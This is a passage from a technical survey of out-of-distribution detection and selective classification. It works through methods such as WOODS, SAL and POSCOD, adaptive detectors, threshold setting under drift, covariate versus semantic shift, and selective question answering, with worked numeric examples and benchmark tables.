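When the OOD images in the mixture and the test came from the same source, WOODS accepted 11.5% of OOD images on average, against 80% for MSP. The comparison slightly favours WOODS, because its validation data included known OOD images, which an operator would not have. With random images in the mixture instead, WOODS still beat MSP on all five sets, but it accepted 72% of the house numbers. Making the mixture entirely random images reduced this only to 62%.

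Other methods try to pick the OOD inputs out of the mixture first. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang et al., 2024) proposes SAL, which computes the gradient of the classification loss for each recorded input, treating the predicted label as correct. It subtracts the average gradient on ID data and measures how far the result extends in the direction where the recorded gradients vary most. SAL treats inputs above a threshold as candidate outliers and trains a second classifier to separate them from the ID data. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR@95 was 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for a stronger version of WOODS, again with the same OOD source in the mixture and the test.

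The OOD candidates usually include some ID inputs. If 5% of ID inputs exceed the threshold and 10% of all inputs are OOD, then 1,000 recorded inputs yield 45 ID candidates and at most 100 OOD ones. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this noise by sorting the mixture into ID, OOD and uncertain inputs and leaving the uncertain ones out of training.

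All of these methods produce OOD detectors whose scores are in arbitrary units, so adding such a score to r(x) creates the same scale problem as in the linear rule.

### Correcting for the ID inputs in the mixture

An ordinary two-class classifier can supply a ratio in the right units. It learns to tell n_ID training inputs from n_mix recorded ones. Let u(x) be the probability it gives that x came from the recordings. If that probability is exact, its odds are

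u(x) / (1 − u(x)) = (n_mix / n_ID) · p(x) / p_ID(x)

where p is the density of the mixture. Since p(x) = (1 − π)·p_ID(x) + π·p_OOD(x), dividing by p_ID(x) gives

p(x) / p_ID(x) = 1 − π + π·g(x)

Here π is the OOD share of the recordings. Solving for g gives the correction:

g(x) = [(n_ID / n_mix) · u(x) / (1 − u(x)) − (1 − π)] / π

With equal sample sizes and half of the mixture OOD, this simplifies to g = 2u/(1 − u) − 1. An input with u = 0.9 has odds of 9, so g is 17. If u is 1/2, the input is equally common in both samples and g is 1. If u is 1/3, the input is half as common in the recordings as in the training data. The ID half of the mixture accounts for all such inputs, so g is 0. No input can have a true u below 1/3, because ID inputs alone make up half of the recordings.

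The correction resolves the earlier example of two worlds with the same training data. The OOD inputs were wildcats that look exactly like cats in one world and hares that look exactly like rabbits in the other. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs, half of cats and half of rabbits, and 1,000 recorded photographs, half of them OOD. The counts in the wildcat world are as follows.

| Looks like | Training | Recorded | u | g |
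|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 500 | 750 | 0.6 | 2 |
| A rabbit | 500 | 250 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the hare world, the recorded counts in the two rows are swapped, so g is 2 for rabbits and 0 for cats. The impossibility theorem for learning from ID data alone doesn't apply, because the recordings differ between the two worlds.

g is hard to estimate when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose an input is exactly as common in the recordings as in the training data, but the classifier overestimates p(x)/p_ID(x) by 10%. The estimate of g then rises from 1 to 1.2 if π is 0.5, and from 1 to 2 if π is 0.1. The error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove for their detector also grows in proportion to 1/π.

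An operator who sets a penalty for each accepted OOD input avoids most of this problem, provided the OOD share in later use matches the share in the recordings. That operator's rule needs only the odds that x is OOD, which are

π/(1 − π) · g(x) = p(x) / ((1 − π)·p_ID(x)) − 1

Calculating the odds does not involve dividing by π, so a 10% error in p(x)/p_ID(x) changes them by 0.2 when π is 0.5 and by only 0.11 when π is 0.1. The error is magnified only when the objective uses the OOD acceptance rate itself, as it does when a minimum ID acceptance rate is required.

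### Estimating the OOD share with a corrected sigmoid

The correction requires π, which the operator doesn't know. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD ("plugin estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy"), estimates π together with g.

A standard two-class classifier ends in a sigmoid, whose output can be anything between 0 and 1. This is the wrong shape for telling ID data from a mixture, because u has a minimum above zero. POSCOD adds a constant a to the formula:

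P(x came from the training data) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(θ·z))

Here z is the feature vector with a 1 appended, and θ is a vector of weights. The odds that x came from the recordings are then a + exp(θ·z). Comparing this with the derivation above shows what each part represents:

a = (n_mix / n_ID) · (1 − π)

exp(θ·z) = (n_mix / n_ID) · π · g(x)

The constant a accounts for the ID inputs in the mixture, and the exponential accounts for the OOD inputs. Training fits a and θ together, and the OOD share is then π = 1 − a·n_ID/n_mix. With equal sample sizes, a fitted value of a = 0.8 means that 20% of the recorded inputs are OOD.

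In effect, the method finds the kinds of ID input that are scarcest in the recordings relative to the training data. In the wildcat world, these are rabbits. They are half as common in the recordings as in the training set, so half of the recordings must be ID.

This reasoning fails if some OOD inputs look like a random sample of ID ones. Suppose that 100 of the 500 OOD photographs show lifelike toys, half cats and half rabbits, and the other 400 show wildcats. The 1,000 inputs then include 700 that look like cats and 300 that look like rabbits. Rabbits, the scarcest kind, are 0.6 times as common as in training, so the method estimates an OOD share of 40% rather than the true 50%, because it counts the toys as pets.

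Franc and colleagues therefore require the OOD distribution to be a "proper novelty", meaning that it is not a mixture of the ID distribution and something else. They consider this requirement realistic. OOD inputs may still overlap with ID ones, as the wildcats do, as long as some kinds of ID input have almost no OOD lookalikes. A mild violation also does limited harm. In the toy example, the estimated g still ranks inputs correctly, and the violation only makes the linear rule's weight on g 25% too large. Even with the correct g, no selector could tell the toys from pets.

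The formula for the corrected sigmoid is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. Otherwise it is an approximation that an operator has to test on data. POSCOD uses the estimated g in the linear rule for a minimum ID acceptance rate, so the OOD share of the recordings does not have to match the OOD share in later use.

### A certified ID sample

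*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* estimates the share differently. Its loss-based plug-in trains one network both to label the ID inputs and to distinguish ID inputs from recorded ones with a standard sigmoid. The second task gives an estimate of p(x)/p_ID(x), which the algorithm then corrects in the same way as POSCOD.

To estimate the ID share of the mixture, the algorithm needs a small set of inputs that are certain to be ID, meaning that no OOD input could look like them. The OOD density g is zero at these inputs, so p(x)/p_ID(x) equals the ID share, 1 − π. The algorithm can therefore estimate this share by averaging the estimated ratio over the set.

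Narasimhan and colleagues say such a set is easy to obtain, either by choosing prototypical training examples or, as they did, by taking a random sample of ID inputs. A random sample can give a badly wrong estimate when ID and OOD inputs overlap. In the wildcat world, the ratio is 1.5 for cats and 0.5 for rabbits, so its average over a random sample of pets is 1. The algorithm would estimate that there are no OOD inputs, although half of the recordings are OOD. Choosing prototypical cats would be even worse, because wildcats look the same. A set of rabbits would be the right choice, but the operator would have to know what the OOD inputs look like to choose it.

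The error is small when OOD inputs rarely resemble ID ones, as with house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. For near-OOD data, POSCOD's approach seems safer because it uses the lowest ratio instead of an average. But fitting the wrong model can distort a minimum more easily than an average.

### POSCOD on ImageNet

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with mixtures that were half ID and half OOD. The table gives AuSRT in percent, where lower is better. The uncorrected version uses a standard sigmoid, as if the mixture contained only OOD inputs.

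| Selector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Best combination of MSP with a published OOD score | 16.99 | 12.96 | 6.76 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
| POSCOD's g alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's g | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Linear rule, uncorrected g | 7.28 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 7.22 |
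| POSCOD (linear rule, corrected g) | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

POSCOD had the lowest AuSRT on every set. Its largest gain was on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set where the published OOD scores were barely better than MSP.

Most of that gain came from having the mixture. On SSB-hard, the linear rule with an uncorrected g reduced the AuSRT from 17.47 to 7.28, and the correction reduced it by less than one more point. The correction probably helps by putting g on the right scale, not by ranking inputs better. When g was used alone, only the ranking mattered, and the uncorrected g did slightly better than the corrected one on all five sets.

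POSCOD also matched the linear rule with a ratio learned from clean OOD images, and beat it on four of the five sets. The unlabelled mixture can't contain more information than the same images with labels, so this advantage presumably comes from a scale that happened to suit the fixed weight.

These results depend on the training and test OOD data coming from the same source. As in their test with clean OOD images, Franc and colleagues trained the ratio on half of each OOD set and tested it on the rest. SSB-hard has about 50 images in each of its 980 classes, so the training half almost certainly included examples of nearly every class in the test half. The 6.37 therefore applies when an operator's future OOD inputs are of the same kinds as the recorded ones, and it gives little idea of performance on new kinds.

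### When the OOD source changes

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their loss-based plug-in both ways, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and compared it with their two black-box plug-ins, which use only ID data. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve from the paper's conference version, with accepted OOD inputs again counting triple. The ID-only column shows the better black-box result on each set, which slightly favours those plug-ins.

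| OOD test images | MSP | Best ID-only plug-in | Loss-based, same source | Loss-based, random images | Loss-based, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.318 | 0.199 | 0.305 | 0.182 |
| LSUN | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.267 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.249 | 0.292 |

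When the OOD images in the mixture came from the same source as those in the test, the loss-based plug-in performed best on every set in the table except house numbers. When they came from a different source, an ID-only plug-in performed best on three of the five sets, whether the mixture contained random images or OpenImages photographs. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that this mismatch leads to poor density ratio estimates.

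Two of the ID-only wins over the random-image version were by 0.004 or less, and the loss-based plug-in still beat MSP in nine of the ten mismatched tests, so a mixture from another source can be useful. On resized LSUN images, both mismatched versions did better than the matched one, probably because the mismatched mixtures were 90% OOD and the matched ones only 10%. The comparison therefore changes the amount of OOD data as well as its source.

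*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 comparison of detectors on photographs of plant diseases, describes WOODS's data requirements as the most realistic among the methods it tests. Its own mixture, however, combined held-out plant photographs with images from ImageNet-O, an OOD benchmark. Katz-Samuels, Narasimhan, Franc and their colleagues also built their mixtures from benchmark datasets. Inputs recorded from a real system would better match the OOD inputs it receives at first, but they would become outdated as new kinds arrived.

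### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors keep learning during deployment to handle new kinds of OOD input. Some add the inputs that look most ID to a store of ID examples, and others add the inputs that look most OOD to a store of OOD examples. Because these inputs are unlabelled, the detectors learn from their own predictions.

One wrong guess can then lead to others. Suppose a detector scores photographs by their distance from stored photographs of pets, and it mistakes a grey car on a driveway for a sleeping cat. Once the car's photograph is stored as a pet, the next grey car is closer to a stored example and more likely to be accepted.

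Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested adaptive detectors in 96 settings covering images, text and scanned documents. When at most 10% of the stream was OOD and the OOD inputs came in bursts, updating an ID store lowered a detector's AUROC by 0.026 on average. Updating an OOD store lowered it by 0.163, and more than 90% of the inputs in those stores were actually ID.

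Balachandran explains the collapse of the OOD stores as a feedback loop. Stored ID inputs make similar ID inputs look more OOD, so the detector adds those too. Across all the experiments, the fraction of new entries that were wrongly added ID inputs was roughly 0.05 plus 0.945 times the fraction already in the store. Under this formula, a clean store would start with 5% of its new entries wrong, and that fraction would rise to about 90%.

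Some of the damage occurs without feedback, because these detectors store a fixed fraction of every batch, however few OOD inputs it contains. If a detector stores the ten strangest of every 100 inputs and only one of the 100 is OOD, at least nine of the ten are ID from the start. Balachandran likewise finds that feedback matters less when OOD inputs are rare.

The proposed remedy compares each candidate only with a fixed set of known ID inputs, so earlier mistakes can't affect later decisions. In the main experiments, at most 11% of the store's entries were wrong. But the cleaner store did not improve detection, and adding thousands of genuine ID inputs changed AUROC by less than 0.005. These results suggest that the detector would have worked just as well without being updated.

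Methods that update the network itself have the same problem. They typically make it more confident on inputs that look ID and less confident on inputs that look OOD. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tested how well common scores separate the two groups when both consist of corrupted images, such as images with added snow. Even with the best possible threshold, the scores put only about 60% to 76% of images in the right group, depending on the dataset. For the remaining images, the update shifts the network's confidence in the wrong direction.

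### Thresholds set on training data

A detector that never changes can still have the wrong threshold. Balachandran set thresholds on training inputs so that 10% of ID inputs would be rejected, but the detectors rejected 19.4% of fresh ID inputs. (Balachandran calls this the false-positive rate, but it is the rate of wrongly rejected ID inputs, not the OOD acceptance rate.) The fresh inputs had more spread-out features than the training inputs, so more of the fresh inputs looked unusual.

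Balachandran treats this as drift in the ID data. Part of it may arise because the threshold was set on the same inputs the detector was trained on. Thresholds set on held-out test inputs gave the intended 10%, so an operator should at least keep some ID inputs out of training and use them to set the threshold. This also applies to POSCOD, whose published algorithm sets the threshold on its ID training data. POSCOD's AuSRT results don't show the problem, because AuSRT uses the test data to find the threshold for each acceptance rate.

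If the ID data have changed, old held-out inputs won't help, but the operator can set a safe threshold using the stream itself. Suppose the operator is sure that at most 5% of the stream is OOD and wants to reject at most 10% of ID inputs. Of 1,000 inputs, at least 950 are ID, so rejecting the 95 strangest meets the target even if all 95 are ID. Balachandran's version also estimates the maximum OOD share from the stream and adds a safety margin. In each of 1,695 tests with noticeable drift, it rejected less than 10% of ID inputs, with an average of 4.2%.

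However, this method catches fewer OOD inputs than a threshold set with labelled ID data, about two-thirds as many in the median test. It is also unsuitable for heavily contaminated streams. If 20% of inputs may be OOD, the same calculation permits only 80 rejections per 1,000 inputs, so at least 120 of the 200 OOD inputs would pass.

### When drift looks like OOD data

Every method that learns from a mixture has to assume something about its ID inputs. The correction for g assumes that they follow the training distribution. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) points out that real deployment data also contains inputs that belong to the known classes but look different from the training data, and that the WOODS setting leaves these inputs out. A version of WOODS trained on a mixture that included them classified 97.9% of ID inputs correctly, but only 88.1% of the inputs that looked different.

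Balachandran proves that, without labels, no method can always distinguish such a change from the arrival of OOD inputs. Suppose 10% of the training photographs show pets at night, and the detector rates these as the most unusual. Later, 190 of 1,000 recorded photographs are night-time pictures. Owners may be taking more pictures at night, with every photograph still showing a pet. Alternatively, 900 photographs may show pets, 90 of them at night, and the other 100 may show wild animals at night that the detector cannot distinguish from the night-time pets.

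The recordings are identical whether the extra night-time pictures show wild animals or pets. Compared with the training data, night-time pictures are 1.9 times as common and daytime ones 0.9 times as common. The correction therefore gives an OOD share of 10% and a g of 10 for night-time pictures. These estimates are right if the extra pictures show wild animals. If they show pets, the true OOD share is zero, and the selector may reject good predictions unnecessarily.

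The same example shows a limit on what a threshold can achieve. To be sure of rejecting at most 10% of ID inputs, the detector can reject only 100 of the 190 night-time pictures, in case they all show pets. If 100 of the 190 show wild animals, it will reject only about 53% of those. A better score computed from the same features wouldn't help, because the detector can't distinguish the two kinds of picture.

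A few labels would settle the question. If 100 of the 190 night-time pictures show wild animals, the chance that ten picked at random all show pets is less than one in a thousand. An operator who notices that one kind of input has become more common can therefore learn a great deal from labelling ten examples of it.

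## Shifted inputs that still have a right answer

If the extra night-time pictures in the last example all show pets, each still has a correct label, and the classifier may well predict it. The same is true of a blurred photograph or pencil sketch of a dog. Until now, every accepted OOD input has counted as an error. That is right for a car sent to a pet classifier but wrong for a sketched dog. A selector that rejects inputs because of their origin therefore discards correct predictions.

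Here, "shifted inputs" look different from the training data but still fit one of the classifier's labels, while "new-class inputs" fit none of them. Researchers call the first kind of change covariate shift and the second semantic shift.

### Chow's rule returns

The best selector derived earlier assumes a fixed loss, ε2, for any prediction on an OOD input. For a shifted input, the expected loss is r(x), the same as for an identical ID input, because a photograph's correct label doesn't depend on where the photograph came from. If the stream contains only ID and shifted inputs, and every rejection has loss ε1, the selector should accept when r(x) ≤ ε1, which is Chow's rule. This rule doesn't depend on the likelihood ratio g(x), so it stays the same even if night-time pictures become ten times as common. If the stream also contains new-class inputs, the rule depends on g(x) again, but g(x)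 now compares them with all inputs that have a valid label, including the shifted ones.

The difficulty is now in estimating r(x). A network learns its confidence from ID data, so its estimate of r(x) may be poor for inputs that were rare in training. An unusual input may therefore still deserve some suspicion.

### Accepting whatever the model gets right

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) defines the selector's task as accepting inputs that the deployed classifier labels correctly and rejecting all others, whatever distribution they come from. The selector should always reject inputs from new classes, since no label fits them. The right decision on a sketch of a dog depends on whether the deployed classifier recognizes the dog, so it can differ between classifiers.

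They set an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and applied it to shifted versions of ImageNet to show that origin is a poor guide. The table gives percentages for sketches and for "renditions", which show ImageNet objects in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. CLIP is a family of models trained on images with captions.

| Network | Sketches labelled correctly | Sketches accepted | Renditions labelled correctly | Renditions accepted |
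|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 71.6 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 35.5 | 78.4 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 59.6 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

The large CLIP model labels 87.7% of renditions correctly, so rejecting them all would discard many correct predictions. The model accepts 96.1% of renditions, which would count as almost total failure if every rendition were treated as OOD, yet at most 12.3% of renditions can be accepted errors. Accepting every shifted input is no better. The ordinary ResNet-50 accepts 65.7% of sketches but labels only 24.1% of all sketches correctly, so at least 41.6% of sketches are accepted errors.

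Averly and Chao then compared MSP with Max Logit, Energy, ViM and GradNorm. MSP was best at detecting ID errors with every network they tried, and generally best at separating right from wrong predictions on shifted images. No score was consistently best at detecting new-class images. The hardest part was accepting correctly classified shifted images while rejecting misclassified ID ones, because the two groups get similar scores. MSP separated them better than the other scores.

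The task also became easier as the classifier's accuracy on shifted images rose. Training a network to recognize sketches therefore tends to reduce its mistakes on them and make its confidence a better indicator of which predictions are still wrong.

### Corrupted images and new classes together

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) combines ID errors, errors on shifted inputs and new-class inputs in one test. It also proposes replacing MSP with the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, because MSP's ranking depends on the scale of the logits.

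Suppose two pet photographs produce the logits 3, 2, −5 and 3, 1.8, 1.8. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.62. If the network multiplied all its logits by five, its predictions would stay the same, but the MSPs would become 0.993 and 0.995, and the second photograph would now rank first. The margins between the top two logits are 1 and 1.2, and their order is the same at any scale. The margin therefore gives a more stable ranking, though not necessarily a better one.

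The main experiment used EVA, a vision transformer with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The shifted images were ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, and the new-class images came from OpenImage-O. The table gives AURC in percent, where errors include all wrong predictions and any prediction on a new-class image, since the model has no correct label for it.

| Score | ID only | ID and corrupted | ID and new classes | All three |
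|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| SIRC | 3.36 | 5.83 | 13.7 | 6.52 |
| KNN | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| ViM | 8.31 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

The margin's AURC on the full mixture is 17% lower than MSP's and less than half of Energy's. But the full mixture contains about 950,000 corrupted images and only 17,256 new-class ones. Since 1.7% of it has no right answer, the last column mostly tests covariate shift. In the third column, where new-class images make up about a quarter of the test set, KNN beats the margin.

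The margin's lead over MSP also disappeared on two natural shifts. With wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations mixed in, the AURC was 10.0% for the margin and 10.1% for MSP. With Amazon reviews by new users, it was 14.2% for the margin and 14.0% for MSP. Energy was much worse than both on the wildlife photographs, at 34.4%, but close to them on the reviews.

### Learning from past mistakes

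Heng and Soh tested the scores described earlier, which compare an input with training examples the classifier got right and with others it got wrong. For each kind of shift, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with shifted ones. The table shows the AURC, in percent, averaged over ImageNet alone and three mixtures, one each with newly collected photographs, sketches and heavily corrupted images.

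| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 |
| Margin | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 |
| KNN | 13.1 | 5.56 | 36.4 |
| KNN, right against wrong | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong | 7.81 | 4.18 | 21.1 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong, plus margin | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 |

Ordinary KNN measures only how familiar an input looks. Comparing the input's distances to correctly and incorrectly classified examples cut KNN's AURC by 44% on CLIP and by less on the other two networks, so past mistakes evidently provide information beyond familiarity.

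But used alone, the new scores barely matched the margin on the two stronger networks, and on ResNet-50 they were much worse than MSP. Adding the margin to them gave the lowest average on EVA and ResNet-50, though on CLIP the KNN version with the margin did slightly better, at 6.43. On ResNet-50 the gain over the margin was only 0.4 points. Heng and Soh report that their methods beat all the baselines on that network, but with sketches mixed in, MSP had a lower AURC (23.4%) than their best combination (24.1%). The gain was also small on text, where the best combination scored 13.6% on the shifted Amazon reviews, compared with 13.9% for MSP.

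These scores need labelled examples, but not many. On ordinary ImageNet images with CLIP, the KNN version combined with the margin had an AURC of 3.98% with all the labelled training images and 4.58% with 1% of them, compared with 4.83% for the margin alone. The labelled examples are all ID images, so the method assumes that a classifier's mistakes on sketches resemble its mistakes on photographs.

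### The price of judging by correctness

Evaluators only need to know which dataset each image came from to test whether a selector rejects images by origin. To test whether it accepts correct predictions, they need a true label for every shifted image, and they must check which predictions are correct separately for each classifier.

Setting a threshold is harder still. In Averly and Chao's experiment, ResNet-50 answered 65.7% of the sketches at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. Since it labelled only 24.1% of all sketches correctly, at least 63% of the accepted ones were wrong. An operator who checked the error rate only on ID images would miss this. From unlabelled recordings, the operator could tell that sketches had become common, but not how often the classifier got them right.

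Liang and colleagues leave it to future work to choose a threshold and the labelled sample for setting it. Their AURC figures measure how well a score ranks inputs, but not what error rate an operator would get. To set a threshold, the operator has to label some of the shifted inputs or assume that a given confidence corresponds to the same error rate on them as on ID inputs.

### Detectors that fail at detection but still help

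In their materials benchmark, *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied graph neural networks that predict physical properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. Each crystal has a true value for the property, so every input has a right answer, whether it is in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Researchers also use these networks to search for new materials, so a selector that rejected everything unfamiliar would reject many of the materials they are looking for.

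Yu and colleagues divided the crystals by simple rules, such as oxides versus non-oxides, then trained on the larger group and treated the smaller one as OOD. Five properties, four networks and 15 such rules gave 264 usable settings. The 15 detectors had average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

For eight of the detectors, they then measured the effect of withholding predictions on the inputs with the most unusual scores. Their measure is 0 for withholding at random and 1 for withholding the worst predictions first. The averages ranged from 0.14 for the length of the feature vector to 0.37 for kernel PCA, which measures how badly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct an input. So even detectors that barely separated ID from OOD crystals reduced the prediction error.

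This is probably because unusual crystals are harder to predict in both groups, while belonging to the OOD group often makes little difference. The average error was higher on the OOD crystals in only 153 of the 264 settings. For one network predicting resistance to uniform compression, the average error was 0.060 on ID crystals and 0.061 on OOD ones, so even a perfect OOD detector would have been almost useless for choosing which predictions to accept.

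For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on the true ID and OOD labels could not separate the two groups, with an average AUROC of about 0.5. Yet using kernel PCA to choose which predictions to withhold beat withholding them at random in 99% of all settings tested, which must include nearly all the settings for these three properties. The features therefore contained some information about prediction error even where the classifier found none about whether an input was ID or OOD.

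The benefit is modest, since even the best detector closed only 37% of the gap between random and ideal withholding. These tests also used just one training run per network. Detection improved when the OOD crystals were much harder to predict than the ID ones. But computing that difference in difficulty requires true values for the OOD crystals, so an operator can't use it beforehand to decide whether a detector will work.

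### Questions with open-ended answers

An input can fit no label only if the list of labels is fixed. CLIP compares an image with written class names, so an operator can add "leopard" to the list by typing it. Heng and Soh expect most shifts in such models to be covariate for this reason. A system that answers questions in its own words has no list, so almost any question might have an answer it could give. If the model was trained on a large part of the web, it is also hard to say which questions are unlike its training data.

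In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) asked only whether the model's answer would be right. They tested it on a mix of questions from the training source and from other sources. Using softmax probabilities to decide when to abstain worked poorly on this mix because the model abstained too rarely on questions from other sources, relative to those from the training source.

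*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* uses a calibrator, a second and much simpler model that predicts whether the first model's answer is correct. The calibrator is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its inputs are features of the question and the first model's softmax probabilities. Training it partly on questions from outside the original source helped, even when those questions came from a different source than the unfamiliar questions in the test.

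At 80% accuracy on the questions it answers, the system could answer 56% of all questions with the calibrator and 48% with the softmax probabilities alone. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 448 correct answers instead of 384, but also 112 wrong ones instead of 96.

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, April 2026) applied the same approach to questions about images. The answering model zooms in on parts of the image and returns those crops with its answer. A smaller model then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image and whether the answer fits the crops. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these estimates.

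They trained this selector on answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner, to questions about photographs and financial documents, then used it unchanged on five other benchmarks and on two commercial models, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro. The table gives the percentage of questions each system could answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. The first figure in each pair is for a selector of the same size that saw the same crops but was trained only to predict whether an answer was correct, and the second is for SIEVES.

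| Benchmark | Error limit | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (fine details in photographs) | 5% | 1.4 → 9.7 | 0.0 → 23.1 | 40.7 → 95.0 |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images) | 1% | 0.0 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 8.0 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 0.0 → 4.0 | 0.1 → 1.7 | 1.2 → 12.2 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind users) | 20% | 0.1 → 7.6 | 0.0 → 11.7 | 0.0 → 8.1 |
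| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 0.2 → 2.8 | 3.8 → 8.2 | 32.5 → 33.3 |

SIEVES did better in all 15 comparisons, but it still left most questions unanswered in 14 of them. The exception, Gemini-3-Pro on V*, is less impressive than it looks, because the model's error rate was only 5.7% before any answers were withheld. On VizWiz, Gemini-3-Pro answered 43.6% of questions correctly, so an ideal selector could have let through answers to about 54% of them within the 20% error limit, while SIEVES let through 8.1%.

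These figures also depend on finding the right threshold for each benchmark, which requires labelled answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore chose one threshold on separate questions and applied it to o3's answers on all five benchmarks. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and an abstention scored zero. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, while the simpler selector averaged 6.6.

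Judging by o3's accuracy on each benchmark, answering every question would have averaged about 7.5 points. On HR-Bench-8k, where o3 was right 82% of the time, it would have earned 46 points, compared with 17.9 for SIEVES. On VizWiz it would have lost 59 points, while SIEVES gained 6.3. The fixed threshold was valuable where o3 was weak, but it withheld far too many answers where o3 was strong. An operator can't tell whether the threshold is too strict for a new source without some labelled answers from it.

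### Where origin still matters

When no label fits an input, whether to reject it depends on its origin, so scores built to recognize unfamiliar inputs become more useful. In Heng and Soh's results for EVA, the ordinary Mahalanobis score had an average AURC of 5.60% with shifted images, much worse than the margin's 4.11%. With new-class images, it was slightly better than the margin, at 6.60% against 6.80%.

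An input's origin can matter even when one of the labels is arguably right. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) consider a filter for toxic comments that receives mathematics problems or computer code. "Not toxic" is a reasonable label for an algebra problem, so a selector that judges by correctness would accept it. But Abbas and colleagues want such inputs to skip the filter because checking them wastes resources.

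An MSP confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary comments also accepted every mathematics problem. Abbas and colleagues had a language model write examples of OOD text and trained the filter with a third label for them, and the acceptance rate for the mathematics problems fell to zero. The method was less reliable on near-OOD text. When a filter looked for one category of harmful answers and the OOD data were answers from other harm categories, the acceptance rate fell only from 93% to 66% in the harder of two tests.

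In other applications, the system's purpose is to find new classes. A biologist with cameras in a forest may care more about one photograph of a species never recorded there than about a thousand correctly labelled deer. At best, a selector trained only to predict mistakes would reject that photograph along with blurred photographs of deer, without distinguishing between them.
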